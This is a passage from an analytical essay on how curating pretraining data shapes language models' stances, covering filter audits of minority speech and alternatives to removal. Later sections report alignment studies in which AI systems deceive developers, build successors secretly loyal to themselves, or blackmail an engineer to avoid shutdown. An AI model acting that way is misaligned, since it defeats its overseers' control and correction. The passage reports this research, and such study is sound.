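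Lapa LLM reports that its tests on propaganda and disinformation show that the approach works. But *Friend or Foe?*, an outside audit, found that Lapa was the Ukrainian-oriented model least resistant to Russian disinformation when questioned in Russian. Given detailed prompts about ten disputed claims, Lapa assigned the factual side an average probability of 50.5%, compared with 70% for the original Gemma 3. For six of the ten claims, it gave the disinformation the higher probability.

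The audit doesn't show that filtering caused this. Lapa's training also differs from Gemma 3's in other ways, including the large amount of added Ukrainian text, and the audit tested only ten claims. The researchers suggest that the Russian-oriented model may have done best because its training text included more arguments against the Kremlin's claims. If so, a filter could do harm by removing articles that quote propaganda to rebut it.

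*SWARM* tested how well several language models could flag documents that support a narrative. With the most precise model, GPT-5.4, 73% of the documents it flagged did support one, and it found 69% of all the supporting documents. In that collection, 18% of the documents supported a narrative. If only 1% did, the same error rates would mean that, out of 10,000 documents, the model would correctly flag 69 of the 100 supporting ones and wrongly flag about 550 of the other 9,900. Only about one in nine of the documents it removed would support the narrative. The error rate would be lower for web pages on unrelated subjects, but filtering could have this problem in a corpus where most writers on a subject merely report on it.

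Norms may be even harder to classify. The human coders in *SWARM* needed a third person to settle about 5% of cases when a narrative made a concrete claim, such as that Ukraine's army has a Nazi ideology. That rose to 25% when the narrative called for more judgement, such as the claim that Russia's economy is stable and can prosper despite sanctions. A classifier trained on such labels also learns the coders' uncertainty. Even a perfect classifier would detect only what a document supports and could not identify who paid for it.

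### Is a norm more like knowledge or an attitude?

Even if a filter finds the right text, removing that text may not remove what worries the curator. The strongest evidence that filtering can work is in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on ordinary text and others on text without specialised biology that might help someone make a weapon.

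One of their designs uses a word list only as a first check, which avoids the main weakness of word lists. Documents with at least two listed terms go to a classifier, which decides whether to remove them. In the last part of the training data, the word list flagged 9.36% of documents, and the classifier cleared nearly half of those. Because the classifier processed only flagged documents, it used 0.83% as much computation as training. A curator could similarly use a word list to find articles about secret monitoring, then check who published them.

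The filtered models did much worse on questions about the removed biology and no worse on unrelated subjects. They still largely lacked the knowledge after further training on up to 300 million tokens of relevant text. But they could use the information when someone put it in the prompt, so filtering wouldn't stop a chatbot from finding it through live search.

Filtering has been less successful with toxicity. O'Brien and colleagues discuss two earlier studies, by Maini and colleagues and by Li and colleagues, that removed toxic or otherwise harmful text before training. After safety training, the filtered models were sometimes easier to provoke into bad behaviour than unfiltered ones. Both teams suggested that a model may need to understand bad behaviour to avoid it.

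O'Brien and colleagues speculate that filtering works less well against attitudes, such as "aligning with a particular set of principles", than against specialised knowledge. A laboratory method is precise and appears in few documents, so a model that never sees them can't easily work it out. Rudeness requires no special information, and a model can produce it from ordinary words.

On that view, a norm is closer to an attitude. A model that has never seen a vendor's article could still infer from general ideas about property and an employer's authority that secret recording is fine. But campaigns also spread specific claims, such as an invented statistic about time theft or a false statement of what the law allows, which are more like specialised knowledge. A filter has a better chance of removing these claims, unless news reports have already repeated them widely.

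Still, the toxicity results may understate how useful filtering is for norms. Those tests measured whether someone could provoke a model into behaving badly, but the manager with the late team is only asking for help. The model's default suggestions matter more for that manager, and the training experiments showed that text can change a model's defaults. Toxicity filters also change them. Stranisci and colleagues cite work by Longpre and colleagues (2024) in which filtering made unsafe output less common but somewhat reduced performance on standard tests. Stranisci and Hardmeier note that the same work found filtered models were worse at recognising toxic text.

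Removing vendors' articles could have a similarly mixed effect. The chatbot might suggest hidden screen recorders less often, but be less able to answer a manager who repeats a vendor's argument for using them. A developer should test for both effects before adopting the filter, and keep some of the articles if the model can no longer explain what is wrong with the vendors' argument.

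## Measuring what a filter does to minority speech

A developer who filters advocacy out of a corpus will also remove some text by people who sincerely and openly disagree with the norm. That loss can be large even when the filter looks accurate, as an invented example shows.

Suppose a corpus has a million documents about a contested norm. A coordinated campaign to change the norm wrote 20,000 of them, and independent dissenters wrote 80,000. The other 900,000 defend the norm or report on it. A filter catches 80% of the campaign's documents. Dissenters make many of the same arguments in the same words, so the filter also catches 20% of their documents, along with 1% of everything else.

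| | Documents | Share caught | Removed | Left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinated advocacy | 20,000 | 80% | 16,000 | 4,000 |
| Independent dissent | 80,000 | 20% | 16,000 | 64,000 |
| Everything else | 900,000 | 1% | 9,000 | 891,000 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 4.1% | 41,000 | 959,000 |

Only 39% of the documents the filter removed came from the campaign. The other 25,000 were removed as a side effect. The filter removed as many dissenting documents as advocacy ones.

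Overall accuracy does not show this problem. The filter classified 971,000 documents correctly, or 97.1%. But a filter that removed nothing would be 98% accurate, because only 2% of the documents are advocacy.

A more useful figure compares dissenters' chance of staying in the corpus with everyone else's:

$$\text{survival ratio}=\frac{\text{share of dissent kept}}{\text{share of other text kept}}=\frac{0.80}{0.99}\approx0.81.$$

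Relative to ordinary text, the filter cuts independent dissent by about a fifth, and dissenters' share of the topic falls from 8% to 6.7%.

Comparing removal rates can mislead. The filter in this example is 20 times as likely to remove dissent as other text, but so is a filter that removes 2% of dissent and 0.1% of other text, which would do little damage. A strict quality classifier might remove 95% of dissent and 90% of other text. Those rates are close, but dissent would survive only half as often as other text, a survival ratio of 0.5.

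### Three meanings of minority speech

Published audits of filters mostly count text by members of a minority or text about them. They rarely count text that expresses an unpopular opinion, which is a separate category. A Black teenager's post about basketball is speech by a member of a minority, a government report on same-sex households is speech about a minority, and a banker's essay in favour of legalising heroin expresses a minority opinion. The same text can belong to all three categories, as Ulrichs's pamphlets against the punishment of homosexuality did.

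A filter can remove one of these kinds of speech and keep another. A list of rude words might remove the teenager's slang but keep the banker's essay, while a classifier trained to find drug-law campaigns might do the reverse. Audits of how filters treat dialect and identity are therefore only indirect evidence of how they treat dissent.

### Speech by minorities

The best-known early audit examined C4, whose makers dropped every page that contained a word from a public list of "bad" words, originally compiled to keep such words out of a search engine's autocomplete suggestions. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) compared the corpus before and after this step. They identified dialects with an existing statistical model built from 60 million tweets and census data on race and ethnicity. The word list removed 42% of the documents that the model classed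 as African American English and 32% of those classed as Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those classed as White-aligned English. The survival ratio for African American English relative to White-aligned English is $0.58/0.938\approx0.62$.

An auditor who read a random sample of the removed documents could easily miss the loss of dialect text. The list removed about 30 million documents in all. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) counted 447,032 documents in African American Language, their name for the dialect, before the list was applied and 280,604 after. So only about one in 180 of the removed documents was in the dialect.

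Deas and colleagues also asked three native speakers to read texts that the same statistical model had picked out of C4. Among texts the model rated at least 90% likely to be in the dialect, the readers found features of the dialect in only 23%. Many of the others were lists of search terms or performers' names, so the removal rate for real examples of the dialect could be higher or lower than 42%.

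The same team tested 16 more recent filters, including language, toxicity and quality classifiers, on web text from a lightly filtered collection. Thirteen gave lower average scores to African American Language than to White Mainstream English, so they were more likely to remove it. Two of the other three used Wikipedia as an example of good writing.

Average scores don't show how many documents a developer would lose, because that depends on the cut-off. Some of the gap may also come from length instead of dialect, since the African American texts were about a third shorter on average and many quality classifiers give short documents lower scores. Among the African American texts, 11 of the filters were most likely to keep conversation transcripts, and 12 were more likely to keep tweets than hip-hop lyrics. A single removal rate for the whole dialect can hide these differences.

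Counting surviving documents also doesn't show who wrote them. Among texts in the filtered C4 that did have features of the dialect, the readers thought 51% were probably not by native speakers. Some came from companies' social media accounts that imitated the dialect to sell things. Counting these posts as minority speech would overstate how much of it survived the filter.

Quality classifiers can also favour some writers without a word list. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) rebuilt the classifier that OpenAI used to select web text for GPT-3. The classifier compares a document with books, Wikipedia and pages linked from Reddit. They ran it on 910,000 articles from 1,410 American high-school newspapers.

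Articles scored higher if they came from larger schools or from urban areas, better-educated areas, or areas with more expensive homes. The individual effects were modest. The average score was one point higher where the share of adults with a degree was 17 percentage points higher, or where home values were twice as high. All the measured factors together explained only 14% of the variation between schools.

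The students' choice of topic mattered more. Opinion pieces entirely about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored about 35 points higher than pieces about food. Doubling an article's length added nine points, and using "I", "we" or "you" lowered the score by five. Dissenters' political arguments therefore tend to score well, but their personal testimony scores slightly lower.

Students wrote those articles, and adults with a cause may write quite differently. In *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) covered a much wider range of writers. They found 10.3 million websites with a page describing their creators, then ran ten quality and language filters on another page from each site.

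The researchers expected the filters to keep a larger share of organisations' pages than individuals' pages, because organisations have editors and budgets, but they found the opposite. One widely used set of rules removed 28.3% of organisations' pages and 25.9% of individuals' pages. For nearly all the filters, the difference remained when the researchers compared pages on the same topic. Organisations' pages were shorter and more repetitive. This is some evidence against the idea that polished campaigns automatically get through filters more easily than lone critics. But many of the organisations were businesses with pages about their products, and a campaign group's essays might get through much more often.

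Lucy and colleagues also found that pages by people in less prestigious occupations had slightly lower quality scores, with larger differences for particular jobs. When the team simulated removing the lowest-scoring tenth of pages, one classifier removed a third of those by home inspectors. One program for detecting English was also 2.4 times as likely to remove pages associated with Eastern Asia as pages associated with Northern Europe, partly because some of the Eastern Asian pages mixed English with another language.

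### Speech about minorities

Dodge and colleagues also found that C4's filter was more likely to remove mentions of sexual orientation, such as "lesbian" and "gay", than mentions of race or ethnicity. In a sample of 50 removed documents, they judged that 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual. When they sorted 100,000 removed documents into clusters, only 31% fell into clusters that were mostly sexual. Other clusters concerned medicine, science, law or politics.

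The most recent audit, by Stranisci and colleagues, includes the same word list. The table shows the percentage of sentences mentioning each group that the four filters flagged.

| Filter | Cisgender people | Transgender people | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual word list | 48.5% | 76.8% | 47.3% | 61.4% |
| Slur list | 5.7% | 3.5% | 6.0% | 6.0% |
| Dolma toxicity classifier | 23.0% | 20.5% | 23.5% | 25.5% |
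| HateBERT toxicity classifier | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.2% |

The large gaps all come from the sexual word list. The slur list flagged transgender people less often than cisgender people because it has few words aimed at transgender people. A developer who wants to avoid this bias could begin by dropping the sexual word list.

These percentages don't mean that the word list would remove three quarters of everything written about transgender people. Stranisci and colleagues calculated them only on sentences that at least one of the four filters had already flagged. The rate for all sentences about a group is

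$$P(\text{list flags})=P(\text{list flags}\mid\text{any filter flags})\times P(\text{any filter flags}),$$

and the table gives only the first term on the right. Suppose the four filters together flag 10% of all sentences about each group. Then the list flags 7.7% of those about transgender people and 4.9% of those about cisgender people. But if the filters together flag only 5% of sentences about transgender people, the list flags 3.8% of them, and the gap reverses. The results for sexual orientation in C4 make a real bias against transgender people plausible, but measuring it would require a sample from before any filtering.

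The finding that annotators would keep 88.5% of what the filters flagged has other weaknesses. The annotators were two linguistics undergraduates. They agreed on 85% of the sentences, but would have agreed on about 72% by chance because both wanted to keep most of them. Corrected for chance, their agreement was 0.46 on a scale where 1 is perfect, which researchers usually call moderate.

The many disputed sentences in the sample could also have raised the figure. Suppose that 90% of flagged sentences are clear cases and 10% are disputed, and that annotators would keep 60% of the clear cases and 95% of the disputed ones. The true figure would be 63.5%, but a sample with equal numbers of each would give 77.5%. An auditor can correct for this by weighting the results by each group's share of flagged sentences.

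Judging a sentence is also different from judging a page. The C4 list removed whole documents, and an annotator might keep a flagged sentence from a page that is otherwise pornography. The figure is still high enough to suggest that these filters make many mistakes, but it isn't an estimate of how many removed documents are worth keeping.

Stranisci and Hardmeier found more generally that filtering out harmful text made groups vulnerable to discrimination scarcer in the data. In *Who's in and who's out?*, Hong, Kohno and colleagues (2024) call a particularly bad version of this "exclusion amplification", in which groups that are already scarce lose a larger share of their data than common ones. They found it in a filter that keeps images whose captions match them closely, which removed data related to LGBTQ+ people and to non-Western countries at higher rates. This filter works differently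 from a text filter, but the idea applies to the opening example, where dissenters started with 8% of the documents and lost a larger share than the majority.

### Minority opinion

No published audit seems to have run a training-data filter on documents for and against a norm and compared how many of each it removed. Several studies are similar enough to be useful.

C4's word list filtered out some pages about legislation on same-sex marriage. Dodge and colleagues don't report which side those pages took, but removing them left less of the public argument over a norm in the dataset. A word list can therefore remove part of a debate even if nobody designed it to judge opinions.

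Stranisci and colleagues grouped the reasons their annotators gave for keeping or removing sentences. The annotators cited the expression of a political viewpoint as a reason to keep 54 sentences and slanted political framing as a reason to remove 17. One of the sentences to keep accused the Democratic Party of using asylum to bring in voters. An annotator worried about the "loss of some political points of view", although the sentence also makes a checkable factual accusation. None of the four training-data filters had flagged it, but all three guardrails had, so the example is a warning against using guardrails to clean a corpus. The researchers leave a proper audit of political belief to future work.

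In an appendix, Gururangan and colleagues used votes as a stand-in for opinion, adding each county's 2016 Republican vote share to their analysis. An increase of 30 percentage points was associated with a quality score about 3.4 points lower. This doesn't show that the classifier penalises conservative arguments, because the votes were those of adults in the county, not the students, and most school articles aren't about party politics. Republican counties also tend to be rural, and once the team included votes, the effect of living in a rural area was no longer significant. They consider wealth and geography more plausible explanations for differences in students' writing.

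The self-descriptions in *AboutMe* are more direct, because some people state their beliefs. The set of rules that removed 25.9% of individuals' pages removed only 16% of pages by people who called themselves atheists. One language filter placed 32% of pages by self-described Christians in the top tenth of its scores for English. Neither group seems to have been disadvantaged. But an atheist's website may be about gardening, so these figures measure how filters treat groups of writers, not how they treat arguments for those writers' beliefs. The dataset also records people who call themselves activists. An easy next step would be to compare how filters treat their pages and other people's pages on the same topics, provided someone read a sample of the activists' pages to see which were about their cause.

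Ceron and colleagues measured opinions in the text itself. On each of the eight policies, overall opinion leaned the same way in every corpus they examined, however strictly its makers had selected the text. But the least curated corpora, the Pile and RefinedWeb, differed significantly from the Olmo 3 corpora in the strength of opinion on foreign and economic policy.

A filter can remove much of the minority's text without changing the direction of the stance score. If 80 documents support a policy and 20 oppose it, the score is 0.6. Removing half of the opposing documents and none of the others raises the score to 0.78 but leaves its direction unchanged.

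From Dolma 3 to the more selective Dolmino 3, the share of left-leaning documents fell by 20% and that of the less common right-leaning ones by 15%. In this case, stricter selection did not coincide with a larger loss for the smaller side. But the corpora also contain different material, so comparing them doesn't isolate a filter's effect. Left and right are also broad categories, and a corpus could keep its balance between them while losing nearly all the documents that oppose, say, solitary confinement.

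Accuracy doesn't seem to protect dissenting text from the filter either. Gururangan and colleagues scored about 17,600 news articles and found no significant difference in scores between outlets that fact-checkers rated reliable and those they rated unreliable. An article claiming that Germany was starving unvaccinated people to death scored 0.93 out of 1. The filter can therefore keep a well-written falsehood and remove an accurate but informal complaint.

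A comparison of two Chinese-language encyclopaedias suggests what a model may lose when its training data lacks dissent. Yang and Roberts (2021), in *Censorship of Online Encyclopedias*, compared Chinese Wikipedia, which the government blocks, with Baidu Baike, a domestic site whose staff review every edit before publication. Baidu Baike had 16 times as many entries but none on the 1989 Tiananmen Square crackdown or on several well-known dissidents.

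Yang and Roberts used word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers based on the words that appear near it. Earlier researchers had trained one set on each encyclopaedia with the same method. The two sets differed significantly in how they associated words about democracy, freedom and protest with positive and negative words. Yang and Roberts then trained programs on the same headlines to judge whether news was good or bad, changing only the embeddings. The programs gave significantly different answers for headlines about elections, protest and the Communist Party.

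The encyclopaedias differ in their contributors as well as in censorship, and Baidu Baike requires official sources on sensitive subjects. Embeddings are also much simpler than current language models. But the headline test shows that gaps in one body of text can affect a program even when its later training is identical. A filter audit can miss such gaps because it counts only documents that exist. If people have already stopped writing out of fear, a filter can have a perfect survival ratio and still leave a corpus with almost no dissent.

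### Testing a filter before use

A developer can run the missing audit on a filter before applying it to a corpus.

1. **Set limits first.** Decide how much collateral removal is acceptable before seeing any results. For example, the developer might require at least 80% of removals to be correct and a survival ratio of at least 0.95 for open dissent.

2. **Sample text from before any filtering.** Search for the topic and sort the documents into covert campaigns against the norm, covert campaigns for it, open dissent, open defence and neutral reports. Include personal testimony, text in minority dialects, and articles that quote a campaign in order to rebut it.

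3. **Choose the labellers carefully.** Use at least three people, including someone who holds the minority view and someone the norm affects. Don't show them the filter's decisions. Publish how often they agree beyond chance, and keep the documents they disagree about, since those are the ones the filter is most likely to get wrong.

4. **Use enough documents.** If a filter removes none of 300 dissenting documents, the true rate could still be about 1%. Reliably telling a removal rate of 6% from one of 4% takes about 1,900 documents in each group.

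5. **Change one thing at a time.** Rewrite some documents to argue the opposite conclusion with the same tone and quality of evidence. In other pairs, change only the dialect or the group mentioned. This separates the effect of an opinion from the effect of who holds it or whom it concerns. Some pairs should call for a petition or march, because *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) found that Chinese chatbots refused requests to mobilise people more often even when the cause was peaceful and pro-government.

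6. **Run every stage with its real cut-off.** Small losses add up. Three filters that each have a survival ratio of 0.9 for dissent leave a combined ratio of about 0.73 if their errors are unrelated.

7. **Report each group separately.** Give the number of documents before and after, the survival ratio and the share of removals that were correct. If the sample over-represents difficult cases, weight the results to match the corpus.

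8. **Train small models too.** Train one on the filtered text, one on the unfiltered text, and one on text from which the developer has removed the same number of documents at random. Ask each to present the dissenters' case and to recognise the campaign's false claims. Counting documents can't reveal losses such as the weaker recognition of toxic text that Longpre and colleagues found in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*.

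9. **If the filter fails, add a second check.** In the opening example, the developer could have people look for a hidden sponsor or copied messages in the 41,000 flagged documents, and remove only those where they find one. Suppose this check confirms 90% of the campaign's documents and wrongly confirms 10% of the others. The filter would then remove 14,400 campaign documents, 1,600 dissenting ones and 900 others. It would catch 72% of the campaign instead of 80%, but 85% of its removals would be correct, and the survival ratio for dissent would rise from 0.81 to 0.98.

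## Adding, reweighting, labelling or rewriting text instead of removing it

Even a filter with a second check removes some independent dissent along with the campaign's text. A developer can avoid that loss by keeping the text in the corpus and changing its weight, labelling its origin, or adding other text on the subject.

Suppose a corpus has 1,000 documents about secretly recording employees' screens, and software vendors wrote 300 of them. The developer could remove near-copies, give the vendors' articles less weight in training, rewrite them with the missing context, label them, or add text that presents the opposing view. Nobody seems to have compared all five methods on a contested human norm. The best evidence concerns toxic text, harmful requests and descriptions of AI systems.

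### Making volume count for less

Removing near-copies is the mildest option, but the usual rule of keeping one copy treats an open letter that 500 people chose to repost the same as a press release that one company placed on 500 sites. To reflect some of the letter's popularity, a developer could give $n$ near-copies a combined weight of $n^{a}$, where $a$ is between 0 and 1. The 500 copies would count as one document with $a=0$ and about 22 with $a=0.5$. The press release would get the same extra weight unless someone checked who posted the copies.

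Some advocacy documents repeat the same phrases without being near-copies of each other. Brazilek and Tidmarsh wrote training documents about animal welfare on many subjects and in many formats, but repeated phrases such as "sentient beings" throughout because they expected repetition to strengthen the association. Removing near-copies would probably miss most of these documents.

Lowering a source's weight works on separately written articles as well. If a source supplies a share $s$ of the text on a subject and each of its documents gets the weight $w$, its new share is

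$$s'=\frac{ws}{ws+(1-s)}.$$

To cut the vendors' share from 30% to 10%, the developer could give their articles a weight of about 0.26, for example by keeping a random quarter of them. Mistakes do less harm this way than with a filter, because an argument that several independent dissenters make will probably survive even if the developer wrongly groups them with the vendors. But a model's stance may not change in proportion to the cut. In the brand experiment by Graf and colleagues, reducing the planted text a hundredfold still left more than half of the shift in the largest base model.

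A weight of zero can even backfire, at least with toxic text. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained models with about a billion parameters on some 20 billion tokens of C4 plus text from the forum 4chan. The 4chan share ran from 0% to 25% in five-point steps, with two models trained on each mixture. The team then tried several ways of making the models less toxic. The table gives the toxicity of the models' output on one test, on a scale from 0 to 100.

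| Method used after pretraining | No 4chan text | 10% 4chan text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| A prompt asking for respectful output | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Fine-tuning on sample answers | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Training on pairs of better and worse answers | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

Steering means pushing a model's activations away from the direction that represents toxicity while it writes. Li and colleagues explain the pattern by pointing out that a model has to represent more concepts than it has independent directions, so concepts overlap. They measure the overlap for a concept $i$ as

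$$\max_{j\neq i}|v_i\cdot v_j|,$$

where each $v$ is a direction of length 1. In toy models, the overlap of a rare concept fell as they added more examples of it. A model that has read more toxic text may therefore represent toxicity more separately, so that steering against it disturbs less of everything else. Strong steering still made both models noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text.

With steering, the benefit peaked at 10% and shrank at higher percentages. The models were small, and the team says that developers should find the right amount by experiment. The main warning for advocacy is in the first row of the table, where the 4chan text made the untreated model more toxic. The text helped only because the researchers then acted against toxicity. A developer who never thinks about hidden screen recorders won't train a chatbot to stop suggesting them. So the experiment gives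 a reason to keep some vendors' articles only if the developer plans to cover the subject in post-training.

### Rewriting text with context

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) scored web pages from 0 to 5 for harmfulness. They used a language model to rewrite pages that scored 1 to 3 into educational material explaining the risks. They turned the worst pages into dialogues in which someone politely refuses a harmful request, then turned those dialogues into moral lessons.

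They pretrained models with 1.7 billion weights on different mixtures of data, gave them safety training, and then trained them on school mathematics, which tends to weaken the effects of safety training. The table shows how often each model complied with harmful requests afterwards.

| Pretraining text | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Original web pages | 38.8% |
| Only the safest pages | 43.8% |
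| With rewritten pages added | 33.6% |
| With refusals added as well | 25.1% |
| With moral lessons added as well | 20.0% |

Keeping only the safest pages made the results worse, which fits the suggestion that a model may need to understand bad behaviour to avoid it. Rewriting pages worked better than leaving them unchanged or keeping only the safest ones, but more than half of the total improvement came from the refusals and lessons, which were new text aimed at the same kind of request as the test.

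Rewriting can also destroy information. In the paper's example, a web page about a postcard of a 1920 lynching in Duluth, Minnesota, becomes a conversation in which a mother explains that "some people in our country did very hurtful things". The excerpt printed in the paper leaves out the city, the year and the fact that Americans bought such postcards as souvenirs. The loss would be greater for personal testimony. If a language model turned the memoir of someone who had escaped slavery into a lesson about slavery, the corpus would no longer contain that person's account.

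The choice of rewriting model matters too. Brazilek and Tidmarsh had three language models write animal-welfare documents from identical templates. Models trained on Gemini's documents scored 46.7% on a test of moral reasoning about animals, compared with 38.4% for Claude's and 37.3% for Grok's. The same version of Gemini also marked the answers and may have favoured its own style, and each figure comes from a single training run. Still, if a developer has one model rewrite millions of pages, that model's habits are likely to spread through the corpus.

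For most advocacy, it would be better to leave the author's words alone and add a short note identifying the publisher and any factual errors. Someone has to check the article's claims to find the errors, but naming the publisher is close to simple labelling.

### Labelling text

A label lets a model learn from a text while also learning what kind of text it is. An early version appears in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (2023), by Korbak and colleagues. Software scored each sentence or line of the training documents, then put one marker before those that reached a set score and another before the rest. When using the model, the researchers started its output with the marker for good text.

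The vendors' articles show why this could help. Suppose 90% of them call secret recording acceptable, as do 20% of the other 700 documents. Without labels, the share of all the documents that call it acceptable is

$$0.3\times0.9+0.7\times0.2=0.41.$$

With labels, the model can learn the 90% and the 20% separately. A developer who starts every answer with the label for independent text should get a rate near 20%, even though the corpus still contains every vendor's article. But if the developer leaves the label out, the best prediction goes back to 41%.

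Maini and colleagues scattered a warning marker through harmful passages during pretraining. As the finished model wrote, a program looked one token ahead and discarded the half of the possible continuations most likely to lead to the marker. Together with the rewritten pages, refusals and lessons, this cut the share of harmful requests that succeeded from 20.0% to about 8%.

Labels don't always work well. Li and colleagues tested a method by Prabhumoye and colleagues that labels posts in plain words as toxic or non-toxic. The method cut toxicity from 41.4 to 19.0 on one test, but only from 31.2 to 30.1 on another.

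All these labels record a judgement about content. For advocacy, a label stating the text's origin would be easier to defend, such as "published by a company that sells monitoring software" or "published by a union that represents office staff". Publishers could hardly dispute these facts, and the labels would restore information that text extraction often removes. They might also help a model learn to treat claims from interested parties as cautiously as careful readers do. However, finding out who paid for each article would be difficult, and none of these experiments tested such labels.

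### Adding text

The best comparison of removing text with adding it is by Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*. They wanted to know whether a model behaves worse if its training text is full of badly behaved AI systems, as in much science fiction. They pretrained models with 6.9 billion weights on 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by 50 billion tokens of more selective text. The four versions differed only in what they read about AI:

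- the ordinary text;
- the same text after a keyword filter had removed most discussion of AI;
- the ordinary text plus about 1% of machine-written documents in which an AI system faces a high-stakes choice and behaves well;
- the ordinary text plus about 1% of similar documents in which it behaves badly.

Each test question gave the model a scenario with two options, one tempting but wrong. In one, an AI system designing its successor can make it loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the system's own. For each of the 2,671 main questions, the team had written about 2,800 documents of each kind about similar scenarios. They wrote none for the other 1,503 questions, which came from a textbook and were held out to test whether the effect extended to scenarios the documents didn't cover.

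The table shows how often each model chose the wrong option. The post-trained models had a prompt telling them to be helpful, honest and harmless.

| Text about AI | Base model, main | Base model, held-out | Post-trained, main | Post-trained, held-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 45% | 40% | 34% | 31% |
| Filtered out | 31% | 22% | 28% | 23% |
| Good examples added | 9% | 6% | 9% | 7% |
| Bad examples added | 51% | 40% | 21% | 15% |

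Adding good examples worked far better than filtering, and the advantage remained after post-training. Combining the two helped only slightly more, lowering the base model's rate on the main questions from 9% to 4% and the post-trained model's from 9% to 7%.

The comparison isn't quite even, though, because the filter was crude and the added documents covered the same situations as the main questions. The filter dropped 9.3% of the pretraining documents, including many that merely mentioned machine learning, and the team says it would be unsuitable for a commercial model. The held-out questions reduce the overlap with the added documents, but they deal with the same general risks, such as deception and power-seeking. More general stories about kind and loyal AI characters did much worse than the targeted documents. The experiment therefore shows that adding carefully targeted documents can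 work better than crude filtering, but a more precise filter might have narrowed the gap.

One per cent is also a lot of text, 25 times the share that Wikipedia and Wikibooks have in Olmo 3's final mixture. But much less was enough when Tice and colleagues added it late. In a further test, they added 500 million tokens of good examples in the last stage of base-model training, and wrong choices on the main questions fell to 1%. Bad examples added at the same point raised them to 74%, and after post-training the rate was still 43%, compared with 34% for the model trained on unchanged text. Bad examples spread throughout pretraining had no such lasting effect. A curator with limited time should therefore start by checking the late, more selective part of a corpus for advocacy.

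With the additions, the models' average score on seven tests of general ability fell by two to four percentage points. The team had the resources for only one training run per version, so some of that drop may be chance.

### From AI systems to human norms

These documents were about AI, and the test told the model that it was an AI system, so the model could treat them as descriptions of itself. Text about workplace monitoring describes employers' duties, so the result would carry over only if the model turned what it read about those duties into advice for employers. Brazilek and Tidmarsh offer some evidence that it matters whether the documents are about AI. Documents claiming that AI assistants naturally care about animals raised a model's score noticeably more than documents that promoted animal welfare without mentioning AI.

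There would also have to be little competing text. The added documents faced little of it because descriptions of AI systems behaving well under pressure are rare on the web. People have written much more about how employers should treat staff, so adding the same amount of text on that subject might barely change the balance.

Someone also has to decide which answer is right. Tice and colleagues could label the options without much controversy because hardly anyone defends an AI system that deceives its developers. People disagree about whether secret monitoring or eating meat is acceptable, so they would dispute the labels too.

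Choosing between two stated options is closer to expressing a stance than to showing a disposition, so the result may not hold when a manager asks only for help with a late team.

### Whether additions survive later training

Instruction tuning removed most of the brand preference in the experiment by Graf and colleagues, and it can also weaken the effect of added text. Brazilek and Tidmarsh trained one model on animal-welfare documents and another on questions and answers with similar content. The first scored 77% on their test and the second scored 40%, though the documents contained 27 times as many relevant tokens, which may explain much of the gap. After instruction tuning on 5,000 unrelated examples, the two models scored about the same, at 52.2% and 51.7%.

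OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) tested the documents by Tice and colleagues on a commercial-style model about the size of o4-mini. The researchers gave one copy 340 million tokens of good examples, another the same amount of bad ones, and a third neither, then trained all three to reason through problems. On the original test questions, the copies still differed in the expected direction. In more realistic conversations, the first two copies mostly scored about the same as each other, and at or above the third. On longer tasks that the models carried out themselves, all three did about equally well on average.

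The researchers suggest that documents of either kind may have made AI misbehaviour more prominent to the model. If human norms work the same way, articles for and against secret monitoring could both make a chatbot more likely to treat the practice as contested, and the balance between them would matter less than whether the subject came up at all. The experiment included no safety training, so it doesn't show how added text and safety training interact.

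A few contrary examples can also undo the effect of a large amount of added text on a model's behaviour. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, invented a world in which an AI clerk assigns ships' crews to trading runs, either by a charter of fair rules or by the lowest price. They trained a large open model on 190 million tokens of text about clerks who follow the charter, then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which both approaches gave the same answer. When the two approaches later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. That fell to 13% when 164 of the fine-tuning examples instead favoured the cheaper crew. Yet both versions of the model described and endorsed the charter about equally well in conversation, so a developer who checked only the model's stated views would have missed the change.

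The same team tested charter rules that the fine-tuning examples never demonstrated. Adding documents about the rules raised compliance with them from 19% to 53% in the largest model and from 26% to 37% in a smaller one. The gain was smaller when the documents described the rules without showing anyone applying them. Worked examples are therefore probably more useful than statements of principle alone for norms that post-training doesn't cover. Most of these results come from one training run in one invented setting.

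Anthropic has reported more encouraging results. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes a fictional test in which an AI system can blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. The researchers trained a base model on stories about admirable AI characters and documents about Anthropic's constitution, which states how Claude should behave and why. This cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In separate runs, the benefit of such documents lasted through reinforcement learning, a training stage that rewards better answers. The researchers caution that their results may depend on Anthropic's own methods.

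Explanations seem to matter more than examples of good conduct. When Kutasov and colleagues fine-tuned Claude on about 10,000 conversations in which an AI system passes up an unethical shortcut, the misbehaviour rate fell only from 22% to 15%. It fell to about 3% when the replies also reasoned about the ethics. It fell just as far with a much smaller set of conversations in which the user faced the dilemma and the model gave advice. Those conversations are close to the manager's situation, but the team measured how the model itself behaved, not whether its advice on contested norms changed.

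These findings are easier to reconcile if added text mainly affects what a model learns from its later training. *Model spec midtraining* reports that two models with identical fine-tuning can end up with different values, depending on how earlier training documents explained the behaviour. Anthropic found that adding 41 million tokens of such explanations worked better than fine-tuning alone at every scale tested, from 1,250 to 80,000 examples. If so, text explaining why secret monitoring harms staff would have the most effect when post-training includes compatible examples, and could have little effect when those examples conflict with it.

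### The developer's own advocacy

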